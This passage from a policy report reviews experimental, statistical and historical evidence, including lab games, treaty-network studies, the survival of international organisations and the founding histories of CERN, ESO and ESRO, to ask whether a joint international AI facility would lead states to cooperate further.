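Peysakhovich and Rand's players enforced cooperation themselves by refusing to cooperate with cheats, whereas a treaty organisation usually has a central body to do this. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand tested the effect of central punishment with 516 people. Some played a repeated public-goods game in which a central institution punished those who failed to cooperate, and others played without punishment. Those who had experienced central punishment gave significantly more in a later dictator game. It had no direct effect on their willingness to punish a selfish stranger at their own expense, only an indirect one through their greater generosity.

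The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory. In surveys of 707 and then 1,705 Americans, people with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more in a dictator game. The first survey also measured punishment, which was not significantly related to confidence. These surveys cannot show whether confidence leads to generosity or the reverse, and confidence in the police is an imperfect measure of how good the police are. The published version, *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens* (2017), therefore refers to generosity in its title, where the earlier draft referred to norms.

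If an inspectorate enforced a joint AI facility's safety code, the members might become more willing to help one another but still leave enforcement to the inspectorate. Rules would then have little force in areas the inspectorate did not cover, or after it closed. Members that had to review one another's work might get more practice in objecting to breaches. But the two experiments differed in several other ways, so they do not prove that peer enforcement is better at creating norms.

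### Time pressure and the habit explanation

Peysakhovich and Rand explain their results by habit. Under their social heuristics hypothesis, people turn behaviour that usually benefits them into a rule of thumb, then apply it even where it does not. Careful thought can override the rule. As evidence, they report that the cooperative condition clearly affected 65 people who got at least one of three trick arithmetic questions wrong, but had no significant effect on the 31 who got all three right. However, the experimenters could not randomly assign people to these two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

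The hypothesis predicts that people who decide quickly will cooperate more than people who have time to think. A 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak appeared to confirm this, and Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated it in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Participants in a public-goods game had to decide either within ten seconds or after at least ten seconds. Those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less of their money than those who had to wait, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more. In the original data, people under time pressure had contributed an estimated 8.6 points more.

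About two-thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits, quick deciders appeared to give 10.4 points more. But that comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who naturally decide fast also tend to be more cooperative, so dropping slow people from only the time-pressure group would create a difference even if time pressure had no effect. Still, because so many people missed the deadline, the main result could understate the effect of actually deciding in a hurry.

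The replication weakens the claim that cooperation comes from quick, unreflecting decisions. It does not affect the finding that past conditions influence later behaviour, because Bouwmeester and colleagues did not vary what participants had experienced beforehand. Changed expectations are another possible explanation for that finding. In the experiment by Engl and colleagues, people who had played under a rule expected others to contribute more and were more willing to match what others gave. Changed expectations can affect a decision however long someone thinks about it.

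Ministries, lawyers and parliaments usually deliberate over treaties for months, so if cooperation spread only through habit, without reflection, it would be unlikely to carry over to them. Learning that a partner is reliable, the fourth mechanism in the earlier list, could still lead to new agreements, because officials can cite the partner's record when they argue for one.

### Starting with few members or small stakes

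In some joint efforts, nobody gains by cheating, but success still depends on every participant doing its part. A safety test that several states run together, for example, may be only as reliable as the least careful laboratory. Roberto Weber, one of the three researchers behind the two-game experiment, studied such problems in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006). Each player chose a level of effort, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest level chosen. Groups that began with 12 members reliably ended up with low effort. Some groups that began with two members and grew slowly to 12 kept their effort high, provided that newcomers had seen the group's earlier behavior.

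A group can raise its stakes instead of adding members. In *One Step at a Time*, Maoliang Ye, Jie Zheng and colleagues (2020) compared groups that faced high stakes from the start, groups whose stakes jumped from low to high, and groups whose stakes rose in small steps. The groups that took small steps coordinated best once the stakes were high. The groups that made a sudden jump also had a record of success, so that record was not enough without a small next step.

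Stealing a model's weights is a different problem, because the thief gains even if everyone else keeps their promises. James Andreoni, Michael Kuhn and Larry Samuelson studied a situation closer to this in *Building rational cooperation on their own* (2019). Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with the total stakes divided between the two rounds. They cooperated most when the second round was worth more than the first, but not too much more. Players learned to choose that division, and pairs that chose it gained more than pairs on which the experimenters imposed it.

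States could follow this approach by sharing machine time first, then test results and finally research staff. Moving straight from there to joint ownership of a frontier model would be the sudden increase that these experiments give reason to avoid. The early steps must also demand enough of a partner to test its reliability.

### Mixed teams from hostile groups

Researchers have also studied this question in the field, among groups that already distrusted each other. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian players displaced by the Islamic State to either all-Christian football teams or teams with some Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be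 training with Muslims six months later.

The change stayed largely within football. Players from mixed teams were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not improve consistently. On the five-step scale, this resembles persistence, with only slight signs of anything further. Still, six months is far longer than any of the laboratory effects described above had to last.

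Matt Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, organised cricket leagues for young men from different castes in northern India. He randomly varied whether a man's teammates came from other castes and which teams he played against. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, favoured their own caste less and traded more efficiently with men from other castes. Men who faced more opponents from other castes generally did worse on cross-caste friendship and trade. The benefits extended beyond cricket, although they concerned people from the same area. Working towards a shared goal seems to matter more than contact itself. In a joint laboratory, national teams that competed for contracts or machine time might be in the position of opponents rather than teammates.

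In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) studied 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots. They assigned some of the men to a 16-week computer course, in either mixed or single-religion classes. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in mixed classes did discriminate less than men in single-religion classes, but mainly because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than those who took no course. This supports the earlier concern about projects that exclude some states.

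### Officials and governments

None of these experiments on carry-over used diplomats or ministers as subjects, and there is some evidence that such people behave differently. For *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, Brad LeVeck, Alex Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 people from government and business who averaged 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The participants played an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. They were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers. If experienced negotiators react the same way to unequal contracts or access in a joint project, those inequalities could damage later cooperation more than we would expect from the student experiments. The study did not test whether earlier cooperation would have made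 the participants more willing to accept low offers.

A government also differs from a single player because its officials change. An official who has learned to trust a partner may leave before the next treaty is negotiated, and the successor has only the written records to go on. Newcomers in Weber's experiment did better when they had seen the group's history, which suggests that a shared and credible record could partly replace personal experience.

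Secrecy makes it harder to keep a record of members' cooperation. Engl and colleagues showed every player all four contributions after each round, without names. Members of an AI project could likewise count payments and machine hours, but they might not discover for years that someone had copied the model weights. A state that misjudged its partners in a project worth tens of billions of dollars could also suffer lasting military harm, whereas students in Maastricht earned about €22.50 on average for a session of two and a half hours and could lose only part of that by misjudging the other players.

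Researchers cannot assign states to alliances at random, but a joint facility could randomise some of its arrangements. If it had more qualified applicants than places, it could choose scientists by lottery and then randomly assign them to mixed or single-nation teams. Researchers could compare the groups' later joint publications, moves between countries and willingness to report safety problems to foreign colleagues to see whether the contact had an effect. Further agreements between the scientists' governments would still depend on people who had never worked at the facility.

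## Statistical studies of agreements and organisations between states

Governments have signed tens of thousands of treaties, and there are records of how those governments behaved afterwards. Statistical studies can therefore follow real states over decades, which the experiments could not do. But every government in the data chose its own partners, so the selection effect is a much greater problem than in the experiments.

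### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

A dispute about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s founding treaty shows how hard this problem is to solve. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. She concluded that the legal promise constrained them.

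Jana von Stein re-examined the question in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). IMF staff encouraged governments to accept the article only once they were ready to comply, so the countries that accepted it might have kept payments free anyway. Some of what makes a country ready, such as political will, is not recorded in any dataset. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to accept and later behaviour together, allowing unmeasured causes to influence both. She estimated that accepting the article had little effect of its own.

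Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. But researchers can match countries only on things they can measure, so the comparison does not remove von Stein's main concern. The two sides disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about differences between countries that neither could observe.

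The same doubt would apply to a joint AI facility that required its members to accept inspections. If the members later behaved well, the inspections might have changed them, or only states that would have behaved well anyway might have applied. Screening could still be useful, because a state that accepts demanding obligations gives other governments a reason to think it reliable. That may make later agreements easier even if the obligations never change the state's behaviour.

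### Partners in common

Kinne (2013), in *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, tested whether treaties help governments choose partners. He checked whether two states were more likely to sign an agreement with each other if both had recently signed one with the same third state. The study covers 1,709 bilateral agreements from the Second World War to 1980, including 486 on non-military research and scientific exchange.

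The model treats the agreements as a network that grows one link at a time. At each step in a simulation, a government proposes an agreement to the partner that offers it the most, and the agreement takes effect only if the partner benefits too. How attractive a partner is depends on distance, trade, alliances, wealth, military strength, type of government, shared membership of international organisations and the partner's existing agreements. Kinne looked for the weights on these factors that made the simulated networks most closely resemble the real ones.

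| Type of agreement | Number | Increase in the chance of signing for each shared partner | Increase for each further agreement the other state has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 486 | 121% | 14% |
| Military, excluding alliances | 475 | 76% | 22% |
| Commodities | 413 | 75% | 16% |
| Fisheries | 335 | almost 300% | 23% |

These increases are relative and compare potential partners that are otherwise alike. One shared partner multiplies the chance of a science agreement by about 2.2, and two multiply it by almost five. The chance may still be small, because most pairs of states sign no agreement in most years.

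Kinne suggests several reasons for the pattern. A common partner's willingness to sign with a state suggests that the state is trustworthy, and the text of their agreement shows what terms the state will accept. An agreement can also create a problem for a third country, which then seeks an agreement of its own. When Japan and China revised their fisheries agreement, China asked for access for 4,000 vessels and Japan allowed 600. Chinese boats moved into South Korean waters, and South Korea pressed China for an agreement, which took effect in June 2001. This resembles functional spillover, except that the pressure came from harm to a third country.

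The selection effect can come from anything that makes a whole group of states friendlier at once. In 1960, science agreements in Europe mostly linked states within the same Cold War bloc. By 1970 France had partners on both sides, and by 1980 the agreements crossed the continent. They may have spread from partner to partner, as Kinne argues, but a general easing of tension could also have led many governments to sign at around the same time. Kinne controlled for alliances and trade, and found that adding past conflict or voting at the United Nations hardly changed the results. Alliances had little effect on science agreements, so the agreements did not simply follow existing military ties. None of these measures would fully capture a change of policy in Moscow or Washington.

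The result is also about shared partners, so it does not show whether two states that have already worked together go on to sign more agreements with each other. For a joint AI project, it is mainly relevant to states outside the project. A state that has agreements with several members might find it easier to reach one with the rest.

### First agreements and later ones

Five years later, *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network* (Kinne, 2018) used a stricter test. A defence cooperation agreement sets out how two countries will work together in areas such as joint exercises, weapons purchases, military research and sharing classified information. It does not require either country to defend the other. These agreements were rare in the early 1980s, and nearly a thousand are now in force.

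Kinne compared each pair of states only with itself at other times, so anything constant about the pair, such as its geography or a long friendship, could not produce the result. The model also accounted for changes in trade, wealth, military power, common enemies and voting at the United Nations. But a state might still have gained partners because it was becoming more attractive in ways Kinne had not measured, for instance because its army was improving.

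Kinne separated a pair's first agreement from any later ones to compare two explanations. A better army should make a state attractive as a partner for both first and later agreements. Information from shared partners should matter mostly before the first agreement, because afterwards the two governments know each other directly. The results fitted the information explanation. As the number of shared partners rose from its minimum to its median, the estimated probability of a first agreement rose from about 25% to nearly 75%. Shared partners had no clear effect on later agreements.

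Those percentages come only from pairs of states that signed at some point between 1990 and 2010, and the calculation sets each pair's own fixed tendency to sign at zero. In the model that included all pairs, the estimated chance of signing in a given year stayed well below 1% for an otherwise average pair, however many partners the two states shared. Adding the network still improved predictions. Among pairs that Kinne had left out of the estimation, it raised the share of new agreements correctly predicted from about 35% to more than half.

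Comparing first and later agreements does not rule out one kind of selection. If two hostile governments decided to improve relations, that decision would matter most for their first agreement, and both might sign with the same third states at around the same time. Kinne's test is stronger evidence against a steady increase in a state's value as a partner than against this kind of reconciliation.

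Kinne also found almost no network effect in the 1980s, when military power and trade largely determined who signed. From 1990 onwards, the effect was weaker between states that had exchanged ambassadors, belonged to many of the same organisations or shared a closely integrated alliance. This supports the prediction that governments learn most from cooperation when they have little other experience of each other. It also suggests that an AI project among close allies would do less to encourage later cooperation, because these states already have many ways to judge one another.

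After signing a defence agreement, pairs of states held more joint exercises, traded more arms and had fewer military confrontations with each other. Improving relations could explain both the agreement and the drop in confrontations, but Kinne reports that separate work modelling how states choose partners finds the same patterns. In *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements*, Kinne adds that how much cooperation an agreement produces depends on the network of agreements around it.

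### From one field to another

Evidence for step 4 of the scale, at which members make new agreements in other fields, has to come from studying the same pair of states in two fields. Kinne and Peinhardt did this for the years 1990 to 2010, using defence cooperation agreements and bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country when they invest in the other. They modelled the two networks of agreements together because each kind of agreement might affect the other.

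States were about 21% less likely to sign an investment treaty with a defence partner than with another state, but an existing investment treaty raised the chance of a defence agreement by about 95%. Whether one agreement made the other more likely therefore depended on which came first.

Kinne and Peinhardt attribute the difference to what governments want from each kind of agreement. Countries whose companies invest abroad prefer investment partners they have some influence over. Defence partners are closer to equals, and each has other partners whose interests it must consider. Signing more defence agreements also made a state less attractive as an investment partner. Having similar defence partners had no detectable effect on whether states signed an investment treaty, and the number of investment treaties a state had signed had no detectable effect on its defence agreements.

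The positive result is some evidence against Hoffmann's view that economic cooperation does not extend to security, but it is limited because a defence cooperation agreement leaves the most important decisions to each government. Selection could also explain the result. A government that had already decided to build a broader relationship might begin with investment because that was easier. The model controlled for trade, alliances and similar voting at the United Nations, but unlike Kinne's 2018 study, it did not compare each pair of states only with itself over time.

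Technology agreements can also have effects that the supplier did not want. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from the second half of the twentieth century. Countries that received such help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Selection could exaggerate this effect, because a government already interested in weapons has another reason to ask for a reactor. Still, the finding fits the earlier concern that technical cooperation transfers skills as well as building trust.

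None of these studies isolates projects in which states jointly paid for and governed a technology. The science agreements Kinne studied are the closest in subject, but they include exchange programmes that required little money and no shared machine. A better test would compare states that joined a facility with states that negotiated seriously but failed to join for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government or a domestic budget crisis. Both groups would have started out similarly willing to cooperate. There may be too few such cases for precise estimates, but even a small set would help separate the effect of a project from its members' existing friendliness.

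So far, the treaty studies show more strongly that agreements help governments unfamiliar with each other start cooperating than that each agreement leads the same partners to another. About half of the defence partners in Kinne's data signed again, but many of the later agreements replaced an old one or covered another part of the same defence relationship, so they are poor evidence of spillover.

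### New organisations from old ones

Existing organisations can also create new ones. Cheryl Shanks, Harold Jacobson and Jeffrey Kaplan, in *Inertia and Change in the Constellation of International Governmental Organizations* (1996), called these new organisations "emanations" and distinguished them from organisations that governments set up by treaty. For example, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme established the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to assess climate research for governments.

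In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), Tana Johnson found that staff of existing organisations often help design new ones, and that governments tend to have weaker means of controlling the organisations these officials help to create. Moravcsik found little sign that officials changed the outcome of major European negotiations, but officials may have more influence when setting up technical bodies that attract less attention from ministers.

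This bears on the second mechanism from the theory section, in which a project's staff press for more cooperation. But governments may decide that they want a new body before they ask the people with the most relevant experience to draft its rules. In that case the older organisation only supplied a template, which is step 3 on the scale.

If Johnson is right about control, governments may also become more cautious. A ministry that expects an AI laboratory's staff to design further organisations it cannot supervise has a reason to keep that staff small or limit what they may propose. Either choice would make spillover through this mechanism less likely.

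### How often organisations die or go idle

An organisation that closes early has little time to influence anything else, and closure is common. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, counted 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Governments formally dissolved some, some ended when their founding treaties expired, and wars between members destroyed others.

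The 39% figure combines organisations observed for very different lengths of time, so it is not the chance that a new organisation will close within a particular period. The oldest were observed for two centuries, including two world wars, while those founded in 2005 were observed for only ten years. Closure rates also differ by type of organisation. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815 and finds that minor ones close at considerably higher rates.

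Some organisations continue on paper after they have stopped achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations since 1950 into three groups:

| Condition | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Meets at least once a year and makes some progress on its task | About 52% |
| Zombie | Operates fairly regularly but falls short of the progress expected | Nearly 38% |
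| Dead | Never meets and has no visible activity | About 10% |

Gray's share of dead organisations is much lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's because Gray looked only at economic organisations founded in a shorter and more peaceful period, and counted many inactive ones as zombies rather than dead. Nearly half of the organisations in Gray's sample were either dead or zombies.

That creates a problem for research that only counts shared memberships. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation in North Africa, stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take over its presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012. A widely used dataset records it as existing throughout. If researchers treat such bodies as active, they may underestimate the effect of organisations that work. The five-step scale has a similar weakness, because a laboratory that employed a few people and produced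 nothing could still count as persistent.

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) suggests that an organisation can also lead to cooperation in a new field without first succeeding in its original one. West African governments founded it in 1975 to integrate their economies. It made little progress on trade, but in 1990 it intervened in Liberia's civil war, and Gray reports that many observers now regard its peacekeeping arrangements as the most effective in Africa. However, a war next door gave its members an urgent reason to act. In a later policy brief, Gray treats change as a separate condition for organisations, alongside life, stagnation and decline.

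Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with large and varied memberships lasted longer. The causation may partly run the other way, since an organisation that lasts has more time to attract members. The finding also conflicts with the usual advice to start an AI project with a few like-minded states, unless the founders make it easy for others to join later.

*What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that international organisations end, which suggests that good internal rules may not be enough to keep one going. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an organisation is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leaves, but organisations tend to survive the departure of a dominant regional power. Many of those powers later return, often after reforms. An AI project that depended on one member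 for its chips would be less likely to last until that member returned.

Gray argues that whether an organisation keeps working or becomes a zombie depends heavily on its staff. Organisations with overlapping tasks compete for capable people, and those that attract them and let them make policy are more likely to remain active. The location of the headquarters affects whether good candidates will take a post. Here too the cause may partly run the other way, because talented people prefer organisations that already work, and governments that care about an organisation may give its staff more freedom. A shared AI laboratory would find it even harder to recruit, because it would also compete with private companies.

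## Cases in which lasting rules or institutions followed

Treaty datasets record that one agreement followed another, but seldom who drafted the later one or why governments signed it. For individual projects, historians can often find this information in minutes, letters and early drafts. If two organisations have the same voting rule and the same officials worked on both, general goodwill between the members is unlikely to explain the shared rule, though it could still explain why governments wanted a second organisation.

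Projects such as CERN and the European Coal and Steel Community are famous partly because further cooperation followed. They can therefore show how a joint project influences later cooperation, but not how often this happens.

### Diplomacy and American support in the founding of CERN

CERN's twelve founding states shared a laboratory with two particle accelerators. They intended the larger to be the most powerful in the world, and no European government was willing to pay for it alone. The founders included wartime enemies such as France and West Germany, as well as communist Yugoslavia. CERN's *The convention is complete* explains that each member state pays according to its national income. CERN lists France's 2026 share as about 160 million Swiss francs and Estonia's as about 2 million, yet each country has one vote.

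A conference on European culture in Lausanne proposed a joint institute for nuclear physics in December 1949, according to Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (1995). But governments found it hard to separate nuclear physics from bombs and power stations, and American secrecy limited what physicists could share even with allies.

*I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004) describes how Washington became more willing to share information after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, because secrecy had lost much of its purpose. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi spoke in Florence at a conference of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. With the State Department's approval, he proposed that groups of countries set up joint research centres, above all in Western Europe. European scientists and governments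 took his proposal as a sign that the United States would not obstruct a joint physics laboratory.

The United States had its own reasons for wanting a European laboratory. American science drew heavily on European discoveries, and a laboratory in Geneva could continue basic research while American physicists returned to work on the hydrogen bomb. It would also be a good place to learn informally what foreign scientists could do. Most importantly, Washington wanted West Germany to recover within organisations that limited its freedom to act alone. Rabi named West Germany as a possible member when it had only just regained some sovereignty and did not yet belong to UNESCO.

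Rabi also insisted that the laboratory have no nuclear reactor. He expected governments to put their own atomic programmes and their private dealings with Washington ahead of any shared programme.

Schopper (2005), a former director-general of CERN, argued in *Cern's Early History Revisited* that Rabi's initiative was an important milestone but essentially summarised earlier European efforts. Krige replied, under the same title in Physics Today, that he had meant to show that Rabi had a foreign-policy aim, not to settle who deserved the credit. He added that the French were promoting a reactor, which would have excluded Germany. The two accounts are compatible. Europeans had the idea, and the United States removed an obstacle that they could not remove themselves. States that wanted to build a joint AI facility with American chips would need similar US consent.

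The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced his plan for coal and steel a month before Rabi's speech. Both plans would revive West Germany while limiting its independence, and both had American support. Five of the six members of the Coal and Steel Community also joined CERN. Both agreements came from the same political will, but a researcher working from a list of treaties might conclude that one had led to the other.

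Being associated with European unity could also hurt a project. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a shared army, and CERN's convention was due for ratification the next month. Guzzetti reports that CERN's supporters in parliament denied that it had any connection with European integration, the Cold War or atomic bombs. They presented it as an important laboratory that France would struggle to build alone. The tactic worked, and CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) entered into force on 29 September 1954.

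Keeping CERN separate from other plans probably saved it, but also limited what could follow. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by a historian of science, points out that CERN and the European Communities did not cooperate at all during the Cold War. They formalised their relations only in the 1990s and early 2000s. Particle physics could be pursued on its own, so there was little need for formal relations earlier.

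CERN has lasted as an organisation, and Slovenia joined in June 2025 (Government of Slovenia, *Slovenia officially becomes 25th member of CERN*, 2025). CERN may have lasted partly because it tried to reduce differences in what its members gained. In the late 1950s some members had accelerators on which to train their scientists, while others could not form even one university group in nuclear physics. From the early 1960s CERN offered training and lent instruments to national laboratories, according to Shells and Pebbles. The weaker members got more for their money, and CERN gained more capable users. The members of a shared AI computer could offer similar training to countries with few engineers.

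### Three organisations that borrowed from CERN

Scientists and officials modelled at least three later organisations on CERN. CERN Courier's *ESO and CERN* (2012) covers the European Southern Observatory. ESA's *The ESRO Convention and 'juste retour'* (2014) describes how European governments set up the European Space Research Organisation, which preceded the European Space Agency. EMBO's *Foundation of EMBL and appointment of its first Director General* covers the European Molecular Biology Laboratory.

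| Organisation | Early proposal | Founding treaty | Founding members | Taken from CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Southern Observatory (ESO) | June 1953 | October 1962 | 5 | Votes, contributions and, later, budget procedure |
| European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) | April 1959 | June 1962 | 10 | First draft of the convention |
| European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) | About 1962 | July 1974 | 10 | The idea of a shared research centre |

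The link to CERN is easiest to document for the European Southern Observatory (ESO). Jan Bannier, president of CERN's provisional council, attended the June 1953 meeting where leading astronomers discussed a joint observatory. In November 1954 he and Gösta Funke, a Swedish member of CERN's council, wrote the first draft of ESO's convention. They gave each state two delegates and one vote, and set contributions in proportion to national income up to a limit, much as at CERN.

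Almost eight years passed between the first draft of the convention and its signing, even though the text was borrowed. The supporters had financial and political difficulties in their own countries. In 1959 the Ford Foundation, an American charity, offered $1 million, a fifth of the estimated cost, on condition that at least four of the five likely members signed. It released the money in 1964, when a fourth state ratified the convention.

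CERN also helped ESO later. By 1969 ESO's members were worried about slow progress on its largest telescope, which would have a 3.6-metre mirror. A working group under Funke persuaded ESO to adopt CERN's budget procedure. ESO also copied CERN's practice of holding small, informal meetings between council sessions to settle difficulties. In September 1970 the two organisations agreed that ESO would move its telescope division to CERN, which had experience of building large apparatus and dealing with industry. About 40 astronomers, engineers and technicians worked there at ESO's expense, and the telescope made its first observations in November 1976. Charles Fehrenbach, a French astronomer involved in ESO's early years, later wrote that the move to CERN had saved ESO.

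Astronomers from six countries had called for a southern observatory in January 1954, eight months before CERN's convention took effect, so CERN does not explain why they wanted to cooperate. The same small group of officials might also have written similar rules for ESO if CERN had failed. That explanation is weaker for the rescue, because only a functioning laboratory could have supplied the workshops, project managers and purchasing staff. CERN belongs on step 3 of the scale because ESO copied its rules. Step 4 would also be reasonable, since five of CERN's members made a new agreement in another field and might not have completed their main telescope without CERN's help.

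The evidence that CERN led to EMBL is weaker. According to the usual story, the biologists John Kendrew and James Watson visited CERN in December 1962 and talked there with the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested an international laboratory modelled on it. EMBO's *The meeting at CERN* calls this a founding myth. The biologists also wanted to catch up with the United States, which dominated molecular biology, and that would have been a reason to pool money even without CERN. The treaty creating EMBL came more than a decade after the 1962 visit. If a joint AI facility took as long to set up, the chips specified in the original plans would be several generations out of date.

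### Space research after the International Geophysical Year

During the International Geophysical Year, a coordinated research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists began to cooperate across borders on research with rockets and satellites. *The Prehistory of ESRO 1959/60* (Krige, 1992) says that the International Council of Scientific Unions set up several committees, including the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), to continue the work once the programme ended. COSPAR counts as persistence on the five-step scale because its founders created it to carry on research already under way.

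COSPAR also had a small part in the founding of ESRO. At its first general assembly, in Nice in January 1960, the French physicist Pierre Auger asked colleagues what they thought of a European space organisation. The next month eight scientists from eight countries met at his flat in Paris. The assembly was a convenient place for Auger to find allies, but he and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi had been planning the organisation since the spring of 1959.

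Amaldi and Auger had both helped to found CERN. "We must take CERN as a model", Amaldi wrote in 1959. He based the proposed budget and membership on CERN's, and wanted governments to pay for the programme and scientists to decide its content. Auger rejected a rival model, the six-nation nuclear agency Euratom, because he thought it too exposed to politics.

Amaldi sent his proposal to three national officials who, according to Krige, saw themselves as representing CERN to their governments as well as their governments at CERN. One was Bannier, and another was Alexander Hocker, the chairman of CERN's finance committee, who later led the group responsible for ESRO's legal and financial arrangements. Lindberg had expected officials to have this kind of influence.

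CERN's success helped too. In November 1959 its larger accelerator reached its design energy, which gave European physicists the most powerful machine of its kind. Amaldi published his proposal a month later. When scientists from ten countries met in London in April 1960, several thought their governments would pay at least as much for a space programme as for CERN. Governments had evidently learned what a joint laboratory cost and that it could work.

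Even so, Europeans had strong reasons, unrelated to CERN, to start a space programme. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and European scientists feared that the two superpowers would monopolise space research. NATO was considering a space programme of its own, and its science adviser suggested a European counterpart to NASA, the American space agency. Krige thinks NATO's interest may have done the most to prompt Amaldi to act, because Amaldi wanted to keep space research out of military hands. A purely civilian body could also include neutral Sweden and Switzerland. At the London meeting, a Swedish delegate warned that if the group became a formal body, it would have to notify the Soviet Union to protect Sweden's neutrality.

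Britain's change of attitude is the clearest reason not to give CERN too much credit. British scientists hesitated over CERN in the early 1950s but were enthusiastic about a joint space programme in 1960. Their enthusiasm may not have come from seeing the value of cooperation at CERN, because the British government had just cancelled Blue Streak, a military rocket on which it had spent £56 million, and was looking for partners to help turn it into a satellite launcher.

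The scientists had first planned a single organisation for both rockets and satellites. But governments treated a launcher as a military and commercial asset, and by the end of 1960 both sides expected two organisations. The scientific one was organised like CERN, while the other developed rockets and gave the scientists little control. States planning a joint AI project may face similar pressure to separate safety research from model development, because the same model can have both scientific and military uses.

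ESRO also changed a rule it had copied from CERN. Its first draft followed CERN's practice of awarding each major contract to the lowest bidder that met the technical and delivery requirements. Austria, which ended up staying outside as an observer, then asked for a guaranteed return for every member. The convention signed in 1962 told ESRO to distribute its contracts as equitably as possible, and its members spent much of the next three years discussing what that meant. ESA's founding convention of 1975, which grew out of two revisions of ESRO's, kept this principle of fair return.

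Fair return helped governments build up their own space industries, which gave them a reason to keep paying. The rule would be harder to apply to an AI data centre, because much of the money would go to chip companies based outside most of the possible member states.

CERN belongs on step 3 for ESRO too, with some argument for step 4. Nine of ESRO's ten founding members had also founded CERN, and CERN supplied a draft, experienced people and a convincing example. But the wish for a space programme came mainly from rivalry with the superpowers and from a rocket that Britain no longer wanted.

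All three organisations, like CERN, dealt with basic research that had little direct military use. They are evidence that states which share a particle accelerator may go on to share a telescope, but little evidence of whether the same states would share a technology on which their security depended. Frontier AI has obvious military uses, so it is more like the reactor that Rabi wanted to keep out of CERN than the accelerators he supported.

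### The Coal and Steel Community

The European Coal and Steel Community is the usual example of spillover, although its six members shared control of a market rather than a facility. Its treaty came into force in 1952. An executive called the High Authority could fine companies and propose measures, which a Council of Ministers had to approve, and a court settled disputes. Haas expected other industries to ask for the same arrangement once they saw its benefits.

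*The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) covers the Community's full fifty years and finds that governments regularly ignored its rules. When the common market opened in February 1953, there were no tariffs or quotas between members to abolish. The real barriers were subsidies, cheap loans and discriminatory railway rates, and governments kept many of these. France continued to control its domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty.

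Companies had to charge the prices they published, but the High Authority admitted in 1954 that most did not. It then allowed companies to depart from their published prices by up to 2.5%. French and Italian steel producers challenged this in the Community's court and won. Alter and Steinberg remark that only the High Authority was really held to the rules.

The problem that prompted the European Coal and Steel Community soon disappeared. Its founders had feared that Germany would withhold scarce coal and steel from its neighbours, and France particularly wanted German coal for its steelworks. But transport became cheaper and American coal became abundant. By 1959 Europe had too much coal. The High Authority, the Community's executive, asked for emergency powers to deal with the surplus, but Germany, France and Italy refused. A joint AI facility built mainly because chips were scarce could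 similarly lose its purpose if chips became plentiful.

The steel crisis of the 1970s and 1980s was a fairer test of spillover, because governments then did use the common institutions. Demand fell from 1974, while producers in developing countries added to supply. National rescues were expensive and ineffective. In 1981 ministers declared a "manifest crisis", which allowed the European Commission, by then in charge of coal and steel, to impose production quotas on about 80% of steel products. The Commission negotiated prices and output with Europe-wide industry associations, much as Haas had imagined.

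This did not lead to more integration, although many observers had expected it to. When the steel industry went into recession again in the early 1990s, companies in several countries asked the Commission to intervene, but governments refused to give it the power. Free-market ideas had become more influential, and ministers were tired of paying for steel. The Community expired in 2002, largely unnoticed. Alter and Steinberg conclude that it had triggered no spillover even when it worked as intended.

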